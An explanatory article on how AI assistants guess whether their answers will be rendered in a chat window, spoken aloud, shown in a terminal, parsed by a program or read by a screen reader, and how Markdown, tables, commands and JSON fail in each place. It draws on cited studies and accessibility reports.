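# How AI assistants infer where their answers will be read, heard or processed

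## What an assistant can see of the place its answer goes

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers requests in text. Most people use assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in a chat window, but companies also build the same models into smart speakers, telephone lines, programming tools and office software. In those products, an answer may be spoken aloud, appear in a terminal (a text-only window for typing commands to a computer) or go straight into another program without anyone reading it. Some people who use a chat window do so with a screen reader, software that turns the screen's contents into speech or braille and lets them move around by heading, list or link.

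An answer's *destination* is where it goes and what happens to it there. The model that writes the answer does not see its destination. Someone drafting an announcement has a similar problem if they don't know whether a colleague will pin it to a wall or read it out over a loudspeaker, because the two call for different writing.

### What reaches the model and what does not

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists what a model receives. The input is a series of messages, each with a role that marks its source. User messages contain what the person typed, or sometimes just data that an application passes along. Messages from the *developer*, the person or company that builds a product on the model, contain standing instructions. These are commonly called the *system prompt*, although OpenAI reserves "system message" for text that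 it adds itself. The model also receives its own earlier replies, the results of any programs it has called, and a list of available tools, with a description of what each one does and the syntax it accepts.

In a text exchange, a fact about the surroundings reaches the model only when somebody puts it into one of these messages. For example, a developer can set a cap on the length of a reply in their software. A model that isn't given the cap may run out of room in the middle of a sentence, so OpenAI passes any unusual cap to the model as text. ChatGPT's "standard" voice mode is similar. One program transcribes the user's speech, the model replies in writing, and a text-to-speech program reads the reply aloud. The model receives and produces only text, so a system message states that the conversation is by voice.

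An assistant cannot see the width of the screen, the loudspeaker, the assistive software, or the code that receives the reply and may trim or convert it before anyone reads it. Many requests come through an API, the interface by which a developer's software calls the model. OpenAI writes that in this setting the assistant has "no way of knowing" whether an end user exists apart from the developer, or what that user sees. Even the conversation so far is uncertain evidence, because developers can insert "assistant" replies that the model never wrote.

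Tool calls are an exception because they name their recipient, which an ordinary reply does not. The tool's documentation also gives the syntax for the call.

The destination is only one part of what an assistant may not know about its *deployment context*, which also includes the product, the developer's purpose and whether a person is present to reply. This context can change the content of an answer as well as its format. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for type annotations on a short Python function that probably contains a bug, and wants only the code back. Because other software will receive the result (*programmatic use*), the assistant should add the annotations without fixing or mentioning the bug. If a user asks for the same annotations in a chat, the assistant should add them and then point out the bug.

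### Markdown, and one answer in five places

Assistants often write in Markdown, which marks headings, lists, bold text and code with plain characters such as asterisks and backticks. John Gruber created it in 2004 to be easy to read even as raw text. *Rendering* turns these marks into formatting, so that a word between double asterisks appears in bold without the asterisks. The model produces only the marked text, which some destinations render and others don't.

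Suppose that someone asks how to free some disk space on a server, and the assistant writes this:

````text
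## Clearing old logs

**Warning:** you cannot undo this.

| Folder | Size | Safe to clear |
|---|---|---|
| /var/log/nginx | 4 GB | yes |
| /var/log/app | 2 GB | yes |
| /var/log/audit | 1 GB | no |

```bash
find /var/log/nginx -name "*.gz" -mtime +30 -delete
```
````

This answer works well in a chat window that renders Markdown. The first line becomes a heading, the warning stands out, the table has columns, and the command appears in its own box, often with a copy button.

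A text-to-speech program given the same characters may pronounce the punctuation marks ("hash hash clearing old logs") or drop them, depending on the product. Either way the bold type is lost, and the listener can recognize the warning only because the assistant happened to write the word "Warning". The table is even harder to follow, because the listener hears the column names once and then nine values in a row. The last row is the one that should stop somebody from deleting something, but it is read out as a folder name, "one gigabyte" and "no", and the listener has to remember what the "no" refers to. Hardly anyone could write down the command by ear.

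A screen reader also produces speech, but its user has more control. On a properly rendered page, the user can move through a table cell by cell, hearing the column name with each value, and jump to the next heading with a keystroke. In raw text, the keystroke skips the heading because it is only a line that begins with two hash signs, and the software may or may not announce the table's vertical bars, depending on the user's settings. The user can still go back over the command one character at a time and copy it, which isn't possible with a loudspeaker.

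A plain terminal prints every character as it comes, though some terminal programs render Markdown first. The hash signs and asterisks are clutter, and the columns don't line up because the folder names differ in length, but a patient reader can still get everything. However, a user who copies the lines of backticks along with the command will not get the intended result, because a Unix shell, the program that runs what people type into a terminal, treats text between backticks as a command to run first.

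The last destination is a program that accepts only JSON, a strict notation for structured data. Its parser, the part that reads the incoming text, stops at the first character because no JSON value can begin with a hash sign. The program therefore gets none of the answer, a worse result than the untidy text the terminal user saw. If the model had wrapped the whole answer in a JSON string and properly escaped the line breaks and the quotation marks in the command, the parser would have accepted it. The string would still have contained Markdown, though, and the model would not have known whether the place the program sends its text next could display it.

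Rewriting the answer for one of these places does not fix it for the others. Flowing sentences would suit the loudspeaker, but the person at the chat window would have to search a paragraph for a figure they could find at a glance in the table.

### Why this is a matter of intent

A person who asks for a lasagne recipe wants ingredients and steps in a form they can use where they are, which may be at a desk with a shopping list or at a kitchen counter with wet hands, listening to a speaker. People seldom mention where they are, and someone in the same kitchen wouldn't need to be told.

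OpenAI treats unstated wishes of this kind as part of the instruction. Its 2025 Model Spec asks the assistant to consider the intent and context behind a request along with the literal wording. One of its examples is a user who pastes in an error message with no other text, presumably hoping for an explanation. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argued that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment where instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision added a subsection headed "consider context carefully" and removed much of the detailed style guidance. That leaves more to the model's judgment of the situation, including which format to use.

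OpenAI's Model Spec also limits how far an assistant should go in inferring what a user wants. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage of the new text in which OpenAI faults a purely literal model for failing in cases that users did not anticipate, and then faults a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" for putting its own judgment in place of theirs. Under the rules on context, as Mowshowitz summarises them, a model should use what is known about the user but not overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. An unknown destination is often a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

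People often leave out part of what they need to tell an assistant. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which hired annotators had to convey a fully specified instruction through a chat interface. They conveyed all of it 34% of the time. Those annotators had a complete instruction to work from, so a cook who has never heard of Markdown is even less likely to ask an assistant not to use it.

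Models fill many such gaps unaided. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), left some of them out of each prompt, and measured how often the answers met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases the models satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. A rule like "no tables if the answer will go to a loudspeaker" belongs to both groups. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on format because training has built the most universal preferences into them. Such preferences don't help a listener who is an exception, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to this rule.

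The models in that experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones very likely guess better, but their guesses may still change between versions. GPT-4o's answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim between its May and August 2024 versions. A developer who relied on skimmable answers without explicitly asking for them would have received fewer after the update.

### Ambiguous requests and underspecified ones

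The request "Print the list" is *ambiguous* because it may mean putting the list on paper or writing it out on the screen. "Which three folders take up the most space?" has only one reading, but it is *underspecified* because it leaves out where the answer will go.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. An ambiguous request leaves it unclear which problem the user means to pose, while an underspecified request poses a clear problem but omits something needed to solve it. The paper adds that ambiguity is usually easier to notice, because the competing readings are in the words, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace. A model can assume a value for the missing fact without saying so and give a confident answer, and in a long conversation each later turn then builds on that assumption.

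Huang and colleagues also give a formal test, which considers every complete set of facts consistent with what is already known about a case. If the answer is the same under all of them, it is known. Otherwise the problem is underspecified, and the degree of underspecification, *k*, is the smallest number of further facts that would settle the answer, whatever their values. They built the test for problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, but it extends fairly easily to format. "Paris is the capital of France" works on a screen, through a loudspeaker and in a terminal, so if those are the only candidates, the format is known even though the destination is not. The answer about log files needs a table in one place and sentences in another, so *k* is 1 and the missing fact is the destination.

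*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps in information by their effects. The researchers took well-specified tasks for AI agents (assistants that carry out long series of actions), deleted pieces of information and ran each task several times. They called a gap benign if the agents reliably filled it in and succeeded, divergent if the outcome varied from run to run, and outcome-critical if every run failed. One of their four kinds of missing information is "context", as in an instruction to send a report to the team without specifying which team or whether to use email or chat. By this classification, an unknown destination is benign for the sentence about Paris and outcome-critical for Markdown sent to a JSON parser. But while an agent that lacks a file name may get stuck and notice the gap, a missing destination never stops the work, because the model can always write its answer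 in some format.

*QuestBench* (2025), which tests whether models ask the right question, also uses "underspecification" to mean too little information, as opposed to several possible readings. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses the term more broadly, including ambiguous words and references in its taxonomy of underspecification. Everyday usage is looser still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes call "Jane's sister will come to visit" ambiguous when Jane has several sisters, but that theorists in many fields find it useful to distinguish ambiguity from underspecification. The narrow sense is worth keeping for destinations because the two problems need different fixes. An assistant may find the second meaning of an ambiguous request by rereading it, but it can't learn from rereading a clear question about folders that the answer will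 be played through a loudspeaker.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An assistant can fail to adapt to its answer's destination, as when it sends the log-file table to a text-to-speech program, or it can adapt to the wrong destination. For example, a user at a laptop might mention having asked a smart speaker the same question that morning. The assistant takes this as a sign that its answer will be read aloud, so it turns the table into four sentences and describes the command in words instead of writing it out. The user has a screen that could have shown both, and now has no command to copy. This second mistake is harder for an observer to spot because the answer contains no stray symbols and looks like a slightly wordy reply.

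Most mistakes of either kind are small. Someone hears the word "asterisk" a few times, or has to ask again for a table. But small mistakes add up across many users, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 of systems that interact with hundreds of millions of them. If 100 million people each asked one question a day, and one answer in a thousand suited its destination badly, there would be 100,000 such answers daily. Some users would be affected more than others. A person whose screen reader gets raw text runs into the same problem with every table, and a program that cannot parse the reply cannot ignore the error as a person might.

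Reducing one of these errors also increases the other. If an assistant drops its formatting on slight evidence that its answer will be read aloud, fewer listeners will get formatted answers, but more people reading on a screen will lose formatting that would have helped them. A count of one error therefore means little without a count of the other.

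## How formatted text fails in speech, terminals and programs

The harm from unsuitable formatting depends on how the destination treats marks it cannot use, and on whether anyone is there to notice. A listener hears a stray asterisk immediately, but a program may store a damaged record for weeks before anyone sees it.

### Two kinds of voice system

ChatGPT's standard voice mode runs speech recognition, then a language model, then text-to-speech. *Ready to Speak* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2026) calls this the dominant design for voice dialogue. Other systems, such as OpenAI's gpt-realtime, use a single model that takes in audio and produces audio, with no written reply in between. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, covers both designs and adds a third, GPT-Live, which keeps up a continuous conversation while a separate backend does the work. Developers can keep an existing text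 workflow as that backend, so text written for a screen may still enter the conversation.

*Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between chains of separate components and models that produce audio directly. A chain lets a developer pick the best component for each stage, but its language model tends to write bullet points, sentence fragments and equations. Models that produce audio directly give answers better suited to speech but usually reason less well. In the paper's tests on school arithmetic, the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged fewer than one unpronounceable character per answer, while a related text-only model working step by step averaged 67. On college science questions, the audio model got 21% right and the text model 51%. Both are small models, released in 2024 and 2025, and the gap in reasoning may well have narrowed since.

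Audio models can still pick up written habits, because some of their training material begins as text. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) describes a speech-to-speech model for which written answers were reworked to suit listeners, with shorter sentences, a little deliberate repetition, and the reasoning before the conclusion. If this rewriting is done badly, the model learns to speak in a written style.

In a chain, the developer can miss a formatting fault that every listener hears, because the conversation log holds the written reply and a log viewer that renders Markdown displays it as a tidy list. Somebody has to play the audio to find the problem. OpenAI advises developers to choose the audio design first and then plan the rest of the workflow as they would for text. That is reasonable for tools and approvals, but the wording of replies needs separate attention.

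### Symbols, numbers and links

Written forms such as "14:30" and "NASA" have to be turned into words before a text-to-speech program can say them, a step engineers call *text normalization*. *VietNormalizer* (2026), which presents a tool for Vietnamese, describes this step as often the most consequential early stage of speech synthesis. The right reading varies, since people say "NASA" as a word but "API" as three letters. To make written questions speakable, *Voxtral* (2025) used instructions that spell out "API" but expand "JDBC" to "Java Database Connectivity".

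Speech programs still get many of these wrong. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports a test of dates, sums of money, acronyms, serial numbers, email addresses and formulas. A second AI model compared a transcript of the audio with a list of acceptable readings. The best system was right 65.7% of the time in English and 68.7% in Chinese. Ordinary sentences contain far fewer such items, but an answer about prices or software versions may contain several.

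Web addresses cause trouble in speech whether the system reads them aloud or leaves them out. A spoken address is as hard to write down as a shell command. The rewriting rules in *Audio Interaction Model* (2026) therefore remove addresses before synthesis, along with file paths, code fences, bullet symbols and emojis. But a sentence that began "You can download the form at" then stops there, and the listener can tell that something is missing but can't recover it. A better answer would name the organization and the page, or offer to send the link. Only the model that writes the reply can do that, because a later filter can only delete text.

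Lists lose their structure less noticeably, because listeners can't hear the indentation that shows which items belong under which heading. If the speech program also drops the numbers, listeners can't tell which step "go back to step four" refers to. Tables become harder to follow as they grow. A table with ten rows and five columns has fifty values, which take 100 seconds to read out at two seconds each, and the listener has to remember the second row to compare it with the ninth.

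### Why a listener cannot skim

A reader can see how long an answer is before starting it, skip the introduction and look back at a figure. A listener hears the answer once, in a fixed order and at a fixed speed. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) tested whether these limits make the same answers fare worse as speech. They used GPT-4 to answer 80 requests that someone might plausibly speak aloud, then collected ratings of the answers from 0 to 2, both as text and as audio.

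Ratings for relevance, helpfulness and correctness hardly differed between reading and listening. When people listened instead of reading, the rating for length fell from 1.70 to 1.44, amount of information from 1.72 to 1.59, and ease of understanding from 1.84 to 1.77. Roughly nine in ten of the low marks for length and information were for answers that were too long or contained too much. These drops are modest, but Cho and colleagues had already removed requests for code and other long output, which are the most likely to get lower ratings when the answers are heard.

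People can prefer one answer when reading and another when listening. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared text and audio ratings for 100 prompts. When a prompt asked for an interesting fact about fishes, one answer gave three facts with some elaboration and the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact by 91 to 58. One listener complained that the longer answer "went off course by providing 3 facts".

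Another prompt asked for a six-month story line for professional wrestling. One answer told a richer story, but crowned the champion three months early and broke off partway. Readers marked it down, but listeners preferred it. The paper's explanation is that a plot is harder to check over 72 seconds of narration than at a glance. Both examples are among those on which readers and listeners disagreed most, so they may not be typical. The wrestling example is more worrying for developers, because it suggests that listeners miss some mistakes that readers would catch.

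Some products already give much shorter answers by voice than in text. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) measured 30 replies per model in each interface. Claude's median reply was 76 words by voice and 217 in text, and Gemini's was 44 and 404. At 150 words a minute, Gemini's written answer would take about two minutes and forty seconds to hear, while its spoken one takes 18 seconds. GPT's medians were almost the same in both, at 113 and 118, which the paper attributes to how its voice channel works. Developers who switch to another company's voice product can't assume it adapts its answers the same way.

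### Getting a model to write for the ear

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that its answer will be spoken. Cho and colleagues wrote a system prompt based on radio journalists' rules of thumb. They told the model to use plain words and simple sentences, without brackets or lists. For a long procedure, it was to give only the first three to five steps and then offer to continue. With this prompt, GPT-4's average answer fell from 182 words to 37, and the average number of unpronounceable characters fell from 35 to less than one. Listeners preferred the adapted GPT-4's answers, or called a tie, in 88.3% of comparisons.

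Cho and colleagues also collected 20,000 preferences from people who only listened to the answers and used them to train two small open models. Training and prompting together worked better than prompting alone. Shorter answers don't fully explain the improvement, since the best version of one model, Falcon, wrote slightly longer answers than the original.

Prompting a model to write for speech can make its answers less accurate, which a listener may not notice. When Woo and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be concise and avoid equations, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.3% on school arithmetic and from 55.6% to 34.5% on college science. The answers sounded better, but accuracy presumably fell because the model had used the longer format to work the problems out. The researchers recovered nearly all the lost accuracy by having one model reason in writing and a second, smaller one put the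 result into speech, but this made the user wait. In a test with another model, speech began after about eight seconds if the second model waited for the full reasoning, and after about three if it started early. Many current models reason in hidden text before they reply, which should prevent much of the loss in accuracy but not the delay.

Thonet and colleagues found prompting less effective than training. They tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a coffee-shop assistant and a cooking guide. Even with instructions to write for speech, it gave the price of banana bread as "$3.45". In one measure, they turned each answer into audio, transcribed the audio automatically and counted the words that differed from the original. On the coffee-shop questions, the word error rate was 52% without instructions, 48% with them, 30% after training, and 26% for the reference answers. This measure is probably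 too harsh on symbols, because a correct reading of "$3.45" counts as an error if the transcript spells out "three dollars and forty-five cents".

Their listening test is better evidence. Fourteen people heard answers to 20 questions, all in the same voice, and rated them from 0 to 100. The prompted model averaged 51, the best trained version 68 and the reference answers 95. But the trained version also gave a customer the price of banana bread as "three point forty-five dollars", which contains no symbols but is not how people say prices.

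Model size probably explains the disagreement about prompting. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini followed the instruction almost completely, but a model small enough to run inside a robot or a cheap speaker did not. A separate rewriting step is an alternative for small models. In the coffee-shop test, rewriting did slightly better than training, as measured by a count of awkward symbols and abbreviations, but it increased the time per answer from 1.6 to 3.4 seconds.

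### Terminals

A plain terminal can display bold and colored text, but it doesn't render Markdown. Its formatting comes from escape sequences, short runs of control characters that change how the terminal displays what follows. Markdown's marks have no such effect, so a link appears as words in square brackets with the full address after them. Escape sequences can also end up in the wrong place. If a program adds them to its output and the user saves that output to a file, the file will contain stray characters such as `[1m`.

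Conventional programs avoid this by checking with the operating system whether their output is going to a terminal. The command `ls`, which lists files, prints columns in a terminal and one name per line when another program receives the list. The software around an assistant can run the same check and pass the result to the model.

Wide tables also break in terminals. A terminal window fits a fixed number of characters on each row, traditionally 80, and longer lines continue on the next row, often from the middle of a word. Prose remains readable when this happens, but a table row of 110 characters takes up two rows of the screen, so its last cells appear under its first ones and the table's columns no longer line up.

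With a long command, it matters what caused the break. If the terminal itself wrapped the line, most terminal programs will still copy it as one line. If the assistant's software inserted a real line break to fit the window, the copy includes the break, and the shell treats the two halves as separate commands. The following command copies a website to a server and deletes anything there that the source lacks, except for the users' uploads:

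```bash
rsync -a --delete site/ /srv/site/
--exclude uploads
```

On one line, the command leaves the uploads alone. With the line break shown here, the first line is a complete command that deletes every upload with no copy in the source. The error message appears only afterwards, when the shell tries to run `--exclude` as a command. Many current shells hold pasted text until the user presses Enter, which gives a careful user a chance to notice the break.

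Some characters look correct but break a command. Word processors and chat programs often replace straight quotation marks with curly ones. If this happens to the pattern `"*.gz"` in the command for clearing old logs, the common shell Bash treats the curly quotes as part of the file name. The search then looks for names that begin and end with a curly quote, finds none and finishes without an error, so the disk stays full and the user doesn't know why. A non-breaking space causes a more obvious failure, because the shell doesn't treat it as a gap between words and reports that it cannot find the command. Copying the dollar sign that many guides print in front of a command also causes an obvious failure.

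Backticks help prevent this, because software that tidies punctuation usually leaves marked code alone. If an assistant omits them for the sake of terminal users and the answer is shown in a chat window instead, the Python file name `__init__.py` loses its underscores and appears as "init.py", with "init" in bold.

Terminal users know these faults well, but there are few measurements of how often assistants cause them. Even a terminal that renders Markdown can display it incorrectly. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) cites a bug report about fenced code displaying incorrectly in Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the terminal.

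### Programs

When software receives the answer, it typically requires a precise format, as OpenAI notes in its Model Spec. A model with the manners of a chat assistant might return this to a program that expects JSON:

````text
Sure! Here is the result:

```json
{"folder": "/var/log/app", "size_gb": 2}
```

Let me know if you need anything else.
````

A strict JSON parser fails on correct data if the reply surrounds it with other text. It stops at the "S" of a greeting such as "Sure", or, without a greeting, at the first backtick of a code fence. If the only extra text is a closing remark, the parser reads the whole object and then fails on the remark. Python's standard parser reports this last fault as "extra data" and returns nothing.

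In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,319 school arithmetic problems with a short instruction to reply with a JSON object, the kind of prompt a developer might write before trying the model. GPT-4o put every reply inside a code fence, so none of them parsed, although 95.7% of the answers were right. Gemma 2 9B did the same, with 88.4% right. After another model studied the failures and rewrote the prompt to forbid the fence, 95.2% of GPT-4o's replies were both correct and usable.

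Newer models do better when the prompt contains a full schema, a description of the fields and their types. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 5,000 text records. Nineteen returned invalid JSON less than 2% of the time, including six that never did. The worst, GPT-OSS 20B, did so 13.2% of the time.

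Small open models remain less reliable. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that six of them produced valid JSON 65% of the time, and 96% when a setting restricted their output to what the format allows. Programs that search prose for an answer can also fail. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a pattern search failed on 5% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's replies to easy science questions and 47% of its replies to a harder exam, so testing only the easy questions would have given a developer little warning.

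A tolerant parser can recover many badly formatted replies. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for travel suggestions for 20 invented people. The model often wrote Markdown lists or prose instead of JSON, or reached its length limit partway through the JSON, and the original parser could read only 3 of the 20 replies. A more tolerant parser read all 20, and the number of different places in the results rose from 27 to 131. Anyone who had skipped the unreadable replies would have concluded that the model's suggestions varied much less than they did.

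### Why silent corruption is worse than a crash

A parser error shows where the problem is, so the developer's code can record the error and ask the model again. If 2% of replies fail and each attempt is independent, one retry reduces the failures in 10,000 records from 200 to about 4. If the model's settings make it repeat itself exactly, a retry won't help unless the code also changes the prompt. Damaged data that still parses produces no error, so the code doesn't record a problem or retry.

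Mathematical notation can cause a JSON parser to reject a reply or silently corrupt it. In LaTeX, the usual markup for formulas, every command begins with a backslash, which JSON uses for special characters. A parser rejects `\sqrt` because JSON has no special character `\s`. It accepts `\frac` but reads `\f` as an old printer instruction to start a new page, so the next program receives an invisible character followed by "rac". Galeone and colleagues found that when a prompt suggested LaTeX, 47.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to harder mathematics problems were valid JSON. A rule to write fractions as "3/4" raised that to 77.9%.

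Nested code fences can cut a document short without causing an error. The same three backticks open and close a fence, so if a model wraps a whole Markdown file in a fence and the file contains a code example, the line meant to close the example closes the outer fence instead. Using four backticks for the outer fence prevents this. Lee and Kang asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a four-slide presentation as a Markdown file, using a request from a public log of real conversations. The model wrote all four slides, but a program that extracted the file got only the first slide and part of the second, with no sign of an error.

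Failures like that are uncommon in everyday use. Across 16 models and 248 real requests for Markdown documents, Lee and Kang found broken fences in about 2% of answers. The rate was 17.5% when the model had wrapped its answer in an outer fence unprompted and 0.8% when it hadn't. When the researchers required the outer fence, six of seven newer models, including GPT-5.6, failed at least 96% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 failed 35% of the time. Developers who ask for "the whole file in a code block" therefore risk getting a broken answer if the file contains code. Shell examples, which people are likely to paste into a terminal, had the highest failure rate of any language in the main tests. Nested JSON stayed valid in all 16 models, probably because its opening and closing braces are different characters, so a greeting or fence around the JSON is a bigger risk than the nesting.

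The hardest errors to catch are in correctly formatted output. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes models that returned valid JSON with empty fields. Singh and colleagues found that 17% to 31% of the values in their text test were wrong, depending on the model, even though most of the JSON fitted the schema. Their strict scoring counts "United States" as an error where the reference has "American", but some errors would matter under any scoring. For example, one model recorded a product's target age as 25 to 35 when the meeting transcript gave 15 to 35. A person reading that in a summary might remember the meeting and notice the mistake, but a database would just store it.

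### Who is there to complain

A listener who hears nonsense can tell the model in the next message, and a terminal user can paste in the error. When a program fails, the error goes to a log, and the model receives it only if the developer has written code to send it.

| Destination | What survives | What breaks | Is anyone there to complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech from a chain | Short sentences; warnings put into words | Tables, nested lists, links, commands; some numbers and abbreviations | Yes, at once, though the developer's log may look fine |
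| Speech from an audio model | The same, usually without spoken symbols | Long answers, comparisons, links, commands | Yes, but listeners miss some errors that readers catch |
| Plain terminal | Every character, including the marks | Headings, bold type, wide tables; commands with added line breaks or altered characters | Yes, within seconds if the shell reports an error, later if the wrong command runs |
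| Program | Only the format it accepts | Everything, if there is text around the data; single values, if the fault still parses | Usually not; a crash leaves an error in a log, and silent corruption leaves nothing |

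## What blind and low-vision users run into

In a screen reader's *browse mode*, single keys are commands for moving around a page. A programmer in *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) described pressing H to jump between headings, B for buttons and E for code blocks, and reading with the arrow keys in between. In *focus mode*, the keys go to the application instead, so the user can type. Someone who has just sent a question to an assistant may have to switch back to browse mode before using H to find the answer, or the key will type an "h" in the message box.

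Users can also navigate by lists and landmarks. A screen reader typically announces how many items a list has, and the user can step from one item to the next or skip the rest. Landmarks are larger regions labeled in the page's code, such as the menu or the main content.

In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), which drew 1,780 responses, 67.8% of respondents said they start with the headings when they look for something on a long page. Another 12.5% search for a word, 9.7% read through the page and 3.4% use landmarks. Nearly nine in ten find it useful to hear a heading's level. The 67.8% figure is probably too high for screen reader users as a whole, because WebAIM did not control who took part and more than half of the respondents rated themselves advanced users. Among beginners, 41.4% start with the headings.

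### Why "no formatting" is the wrong remedy

These routes exist only where the page's code marks headings as headings and lists as lists. An assistant might introduce part of a long answer in either of these ways:

```text
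## Before you start

**Before you start**
```

In a chat window that renders Markdown, a line marked as a heading and a line marked as bold look much alike. The first becomes a real heading, so a screen reader announces its level and the user can jump to it by pressing H. The second becomes an ordinary paragraph in bold type. Pressing H skips it, and most screen readers don't announce bold type unless the user has turned that setting on. If the window shows raw Markdown, pressing H skips both lines.

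Cho and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid lists because people would only hear its answers. A developer who gives the same instruction for blind users removes structure that many of them use to navigate. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people about getting help with computer problems, and ten preferred structured, step-by-step answers to long paragraphs. One said that "a giant block of text is almost impossible to skim". Some blind professionals use AI to add structure that a document lacks. In interviews with 39 blind and low-vision software professionals for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (Cha, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), participants described having AI turn badly tagged PDFs into HTML or Markdown.

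Structure does give users more to listen to, because the screen reader speaks it. Participants in a study by Kodandaram and colleagues complained that on discussion forums, announcements such as "heading level 2" and "link" made them lose track of the conversation. A two-sentence answer needs no heading. Plain text can also be a sensible workaround when a particular app handles lists badly, but the lasting solution is to fix the app.

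### Faults of the interface and faults of the answer

Users can often tell whether a problem comes from the app or from what the model wrote by pasting the answer into a text editor, where problems caused by the app disappear. One participant in *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (Adnin and Das, 2024) routinely copied answers into a notepad because reading them in the app was laborious.

Adnin and Das interviewed 19 blind people by video between January and March 2024, and asked them to share their screens and screen reader speech while they used tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. ChatGPT's buttons for copying, regenerating and downvoting an answer had no labels, so users had to learn what they did by trial and error. ChatGPT and Claude lacked proper headings and landmarks, and users got no immediate notice that an answer was ready. Some people moved through ChatGPT by jumping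 between graphics, because each message had a small icon beside it.

The answers had different faults. For example, ChatGPT replaced one man's name with "Chris" while revising his résumé. Participants also found its habitual bullet points robotic, a complaint about style rather than access.

By the following year, some of the interfaces had improved. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025), five accessibility experts tried four assistants. Three were blind and had used screen readers for more than 20 years. The other two were sighted and inspected the pages' code. Each expert wrote a prompt, read the reply and asked a follow-up question, then copied a reply for use elsewhere.

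| Assistant | While it writes | When the answer is ready | Moving between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A message announces that it is working | The screen reader reads the answer automatically | Headings such as "ChatGPT said" |
| Copilot | Silence | The screen reader reads the answer automatically | Headings such as "Copilot said" |
| Gemini | A message announces that it is typing | A message announces the answer, which the user must then find | Headings that contain each question |
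| Perplexity | An occasional "Pending" | The user must find the answer | No headings; the user searches for the word "Response" |

Perplexity's "Response" label looks like a heading but isn't coded as one. A bold line used as a heading has the same defect, but here the company's own code produced it. In all four tools, going back to reread an answer took many keystrokes. Even so, Google's automated checker, Lighthouse, gave every page an accessibility score above 90%, so a developer who relied on that score would have missed most of these problems. The evaluation was a small expert inspection of products that change often, and it did not examine how well the models structured their answers. Participants in Cha and colleagues' study said that updates to AI tools had repeatedly broken access that used to work.

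*Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat page that its researchers refined with a blind co-author. The page announces when the AI is thinking and reads out each new answer. Every message has a spoken label naming its author and a heading, at level 5 for the user and level 6 for the assistant, because pages seldom use those levels for anything else. If the assistant's answer contained a level 2 heading, the screen reader's list of headings would rank it above the message that contains it. The model has no way to detect which levels the page uses, but the page's code can lower the answer's headings to fit.

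### Read Aloud and the block quote

ChatGPT's Read Aloud feature speaks an answer already on the screen. OpenAI launched it in March 2024, and according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT for iPhone and iPad Can Now Read Responses Out Loud* (2024), the company expected it to help people with visual impairments or reading difficulties such as dyslexia. Users can play, pause and rewind the audio.

In *ChatGPT Read Aloud accessibility bug*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, garagewizard reported that Read Aloud spoke extra words at the start and end of each block quote, an indented passage that Markdown marks with `>` at the start of a line. This happened in both the iPad app and Chrome on a Mac. The user wanted Read Aloud to say nothing at these points, or to mark them with a pause or a change of tone. garagewizard argued that the extra words are a barrier for people with dyslexia or difficulties with attention,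 working memory or processing sound.

The model probably did its part correctly. It marked the quotation as a quotation, and the chat window displayed it properly. The failure came when the speech feature turned the visual boundary into words. A better guess about the destination would not have helped, because the user starts Read Aloud after the model has finished writing.

Banning block quotes would remove announcements and navigation that some screen readers provide. In *Blockquotes in Screen Readers*, Roselli (2023) tested several ways of coding a quotation with seven combinations of screen reader, browser and device. Some combinations announced "block quote" before the text and "out of block quote" or similar words after it, while others often read only the text. JAWS, one of the screen readers, also let users jump from quotation to quotation. The announcements that garagewizard considers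 a fault are therefore normal screen reader behavior, and users can often turn them off.

If a speech program doesn't indicate where a quotation begins and ends, a listener may mistake a quoted claim for the assistant's own. A model can reduce that risk wherever the answer goes by introducing the quotation in words ("The landlord's letter reads") and making it clear when the letter ends.

This is one user's undated report, although it describes recordings from both devices. A forum moderator asked whether the problem persisted and closed the thread as inactive, without mentioning a fix. Another complaint on the forum, *Bug*, is that Read Aloud stops when the user switches browser tabs, which rewording an answer couldn't prevent.

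### Instructions that presume sight

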